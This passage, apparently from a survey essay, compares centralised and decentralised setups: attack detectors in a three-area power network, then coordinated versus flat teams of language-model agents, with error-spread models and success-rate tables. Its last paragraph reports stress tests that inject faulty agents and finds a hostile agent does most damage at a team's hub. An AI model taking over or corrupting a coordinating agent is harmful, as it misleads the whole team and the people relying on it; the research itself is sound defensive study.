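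Each detector removes the effects of unknown quantities, such as the system's starting state, from its data. It then combines the remaining data into one number and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. Without an attack, the number has an average of p and a standard deviation of √(2p), where p, the *degrees of freedom*, is how many independent pieces of data remain. An attack raises the average by λ, which measures how strongly the attack shows in the data.

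The centralised detector always has at least as large a λ as any local detector, but it also has at least as large a p, and therefore at least as much noise. Suppose an attack produces a λ of 20 in one area, where p is 10. The shift is about 4.5 standard deviations, which is easy to notice. If the centralised detector has a λ of 40 but a p of 1,000, the same attack produces a shift of less than one standard deviation.

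The centralised detector would not have this problem if it knew what attack to expect, because it could look for that pattern alone. It has to allow for every possible attack, so it also picks up noise from areas the attacker never touched. The local detectors have a different disadvantage, because keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent across three areas limits each detector to a false-alarm rate of only about 1.7 per cent.

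Anguluri and colleagues tested a centralised and a decentralised detector on a standard model of a three-area power network. With a measurement period of 100, the centralised detector did better at every attack strength shown. With a period of 125, the decentralised detector did better against weaker attacks. (They guarantee this up to a strength of 511, but their formula and values give a limit of about 192.) More data does not always improve detection, because it can add more noise than evidence.

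Attacks designed to do as much damage as possible while keeping the probability of detection below a set limit did more damage under the decentralised system. A local detector cannot distinguish some attacks from the normal influence of a neighbouring area, so an attacker who knows this can use those attacks to avoid detection. An operator might therefore run both central and local detectors, although the combined false-alarm rate would rise unless each used a higher threshold.

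### Central and flat teams of language models

Language-model teams allow a more direct comparison because the same models can work with or without a coordinator. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving every structure the same computing budget. The tasks included web browsing, financial analysis, planning and software engineering.

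In the centralised teams, a coordinator assigns work and checks the results. In the decentralised teams, all the agents debate one another. Hybrid teams have a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents. Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. The last column below is calculated from the success rates.

| Structure | Success rate | Error amplification in the work record | Failure rate relative to one agent |
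|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The third column estimates the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not the number of wrong results. It seems to favour central control, and Kim and colleagues conclude that coordinators contain errors by checking work before passing it on. But decentralised teams completed slightly more tasks than centralised ones, and error amplification by itself had no statistically significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

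Success rates depended more on the task than on whether control was centralised or decentralised. In financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63 per cent of the time and decentralised teams 61 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for a single agent. In a planning task whose steps had to be done in order, a single agent succeeded 57 per cent of the time, decentralised teams 33 per cent and centralised teams 28 per cent.

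None of these teams had a hostile member, so the results show only how each structure handles ordinary mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) follows an error as it spreads between agents. If s(t) lists how far the error has reached each agent at step t, the early spread is approximately

s(t + 1) = (1 − v)s(t) + uAs(t).

Here A is the matrix of which agents influence which, u is the rate at which an error passes along a link, and v is the rate at which agents correct it. The error grows at first if uρ is greater than v, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of A. For six agents, ρ is about 2.2 in a star and 5 if every pair is linked, so an error would spread faster in the fully linked team at the same u.

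In the experiments, however, errors spread faster through teams with a central hub than through decentralised ones. In one version of the model, the fitted spread rate was 0.67 for centralised teams and 0.37 for decentralised ones. The number of links alone therefore does not determine how fast errors spread. Agents in different structures may also differ in how readily they accept an error.

This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that coordinators limit the spread of errors. The explanation may be that a central agent that checks the work it receives can stop an error before it reaches the other agents, but any error it accepts goes to all of them at once.

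In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues deliberately inserted mistakes into some agents' work. Performance fell least in hierarchical teams, in which one agent directs others that also talk to each other. But an attacker can choose to take over the agent at the top, and in Abedini and colleagues' experiments, a hostile agent did the most damage when it was at the hub.
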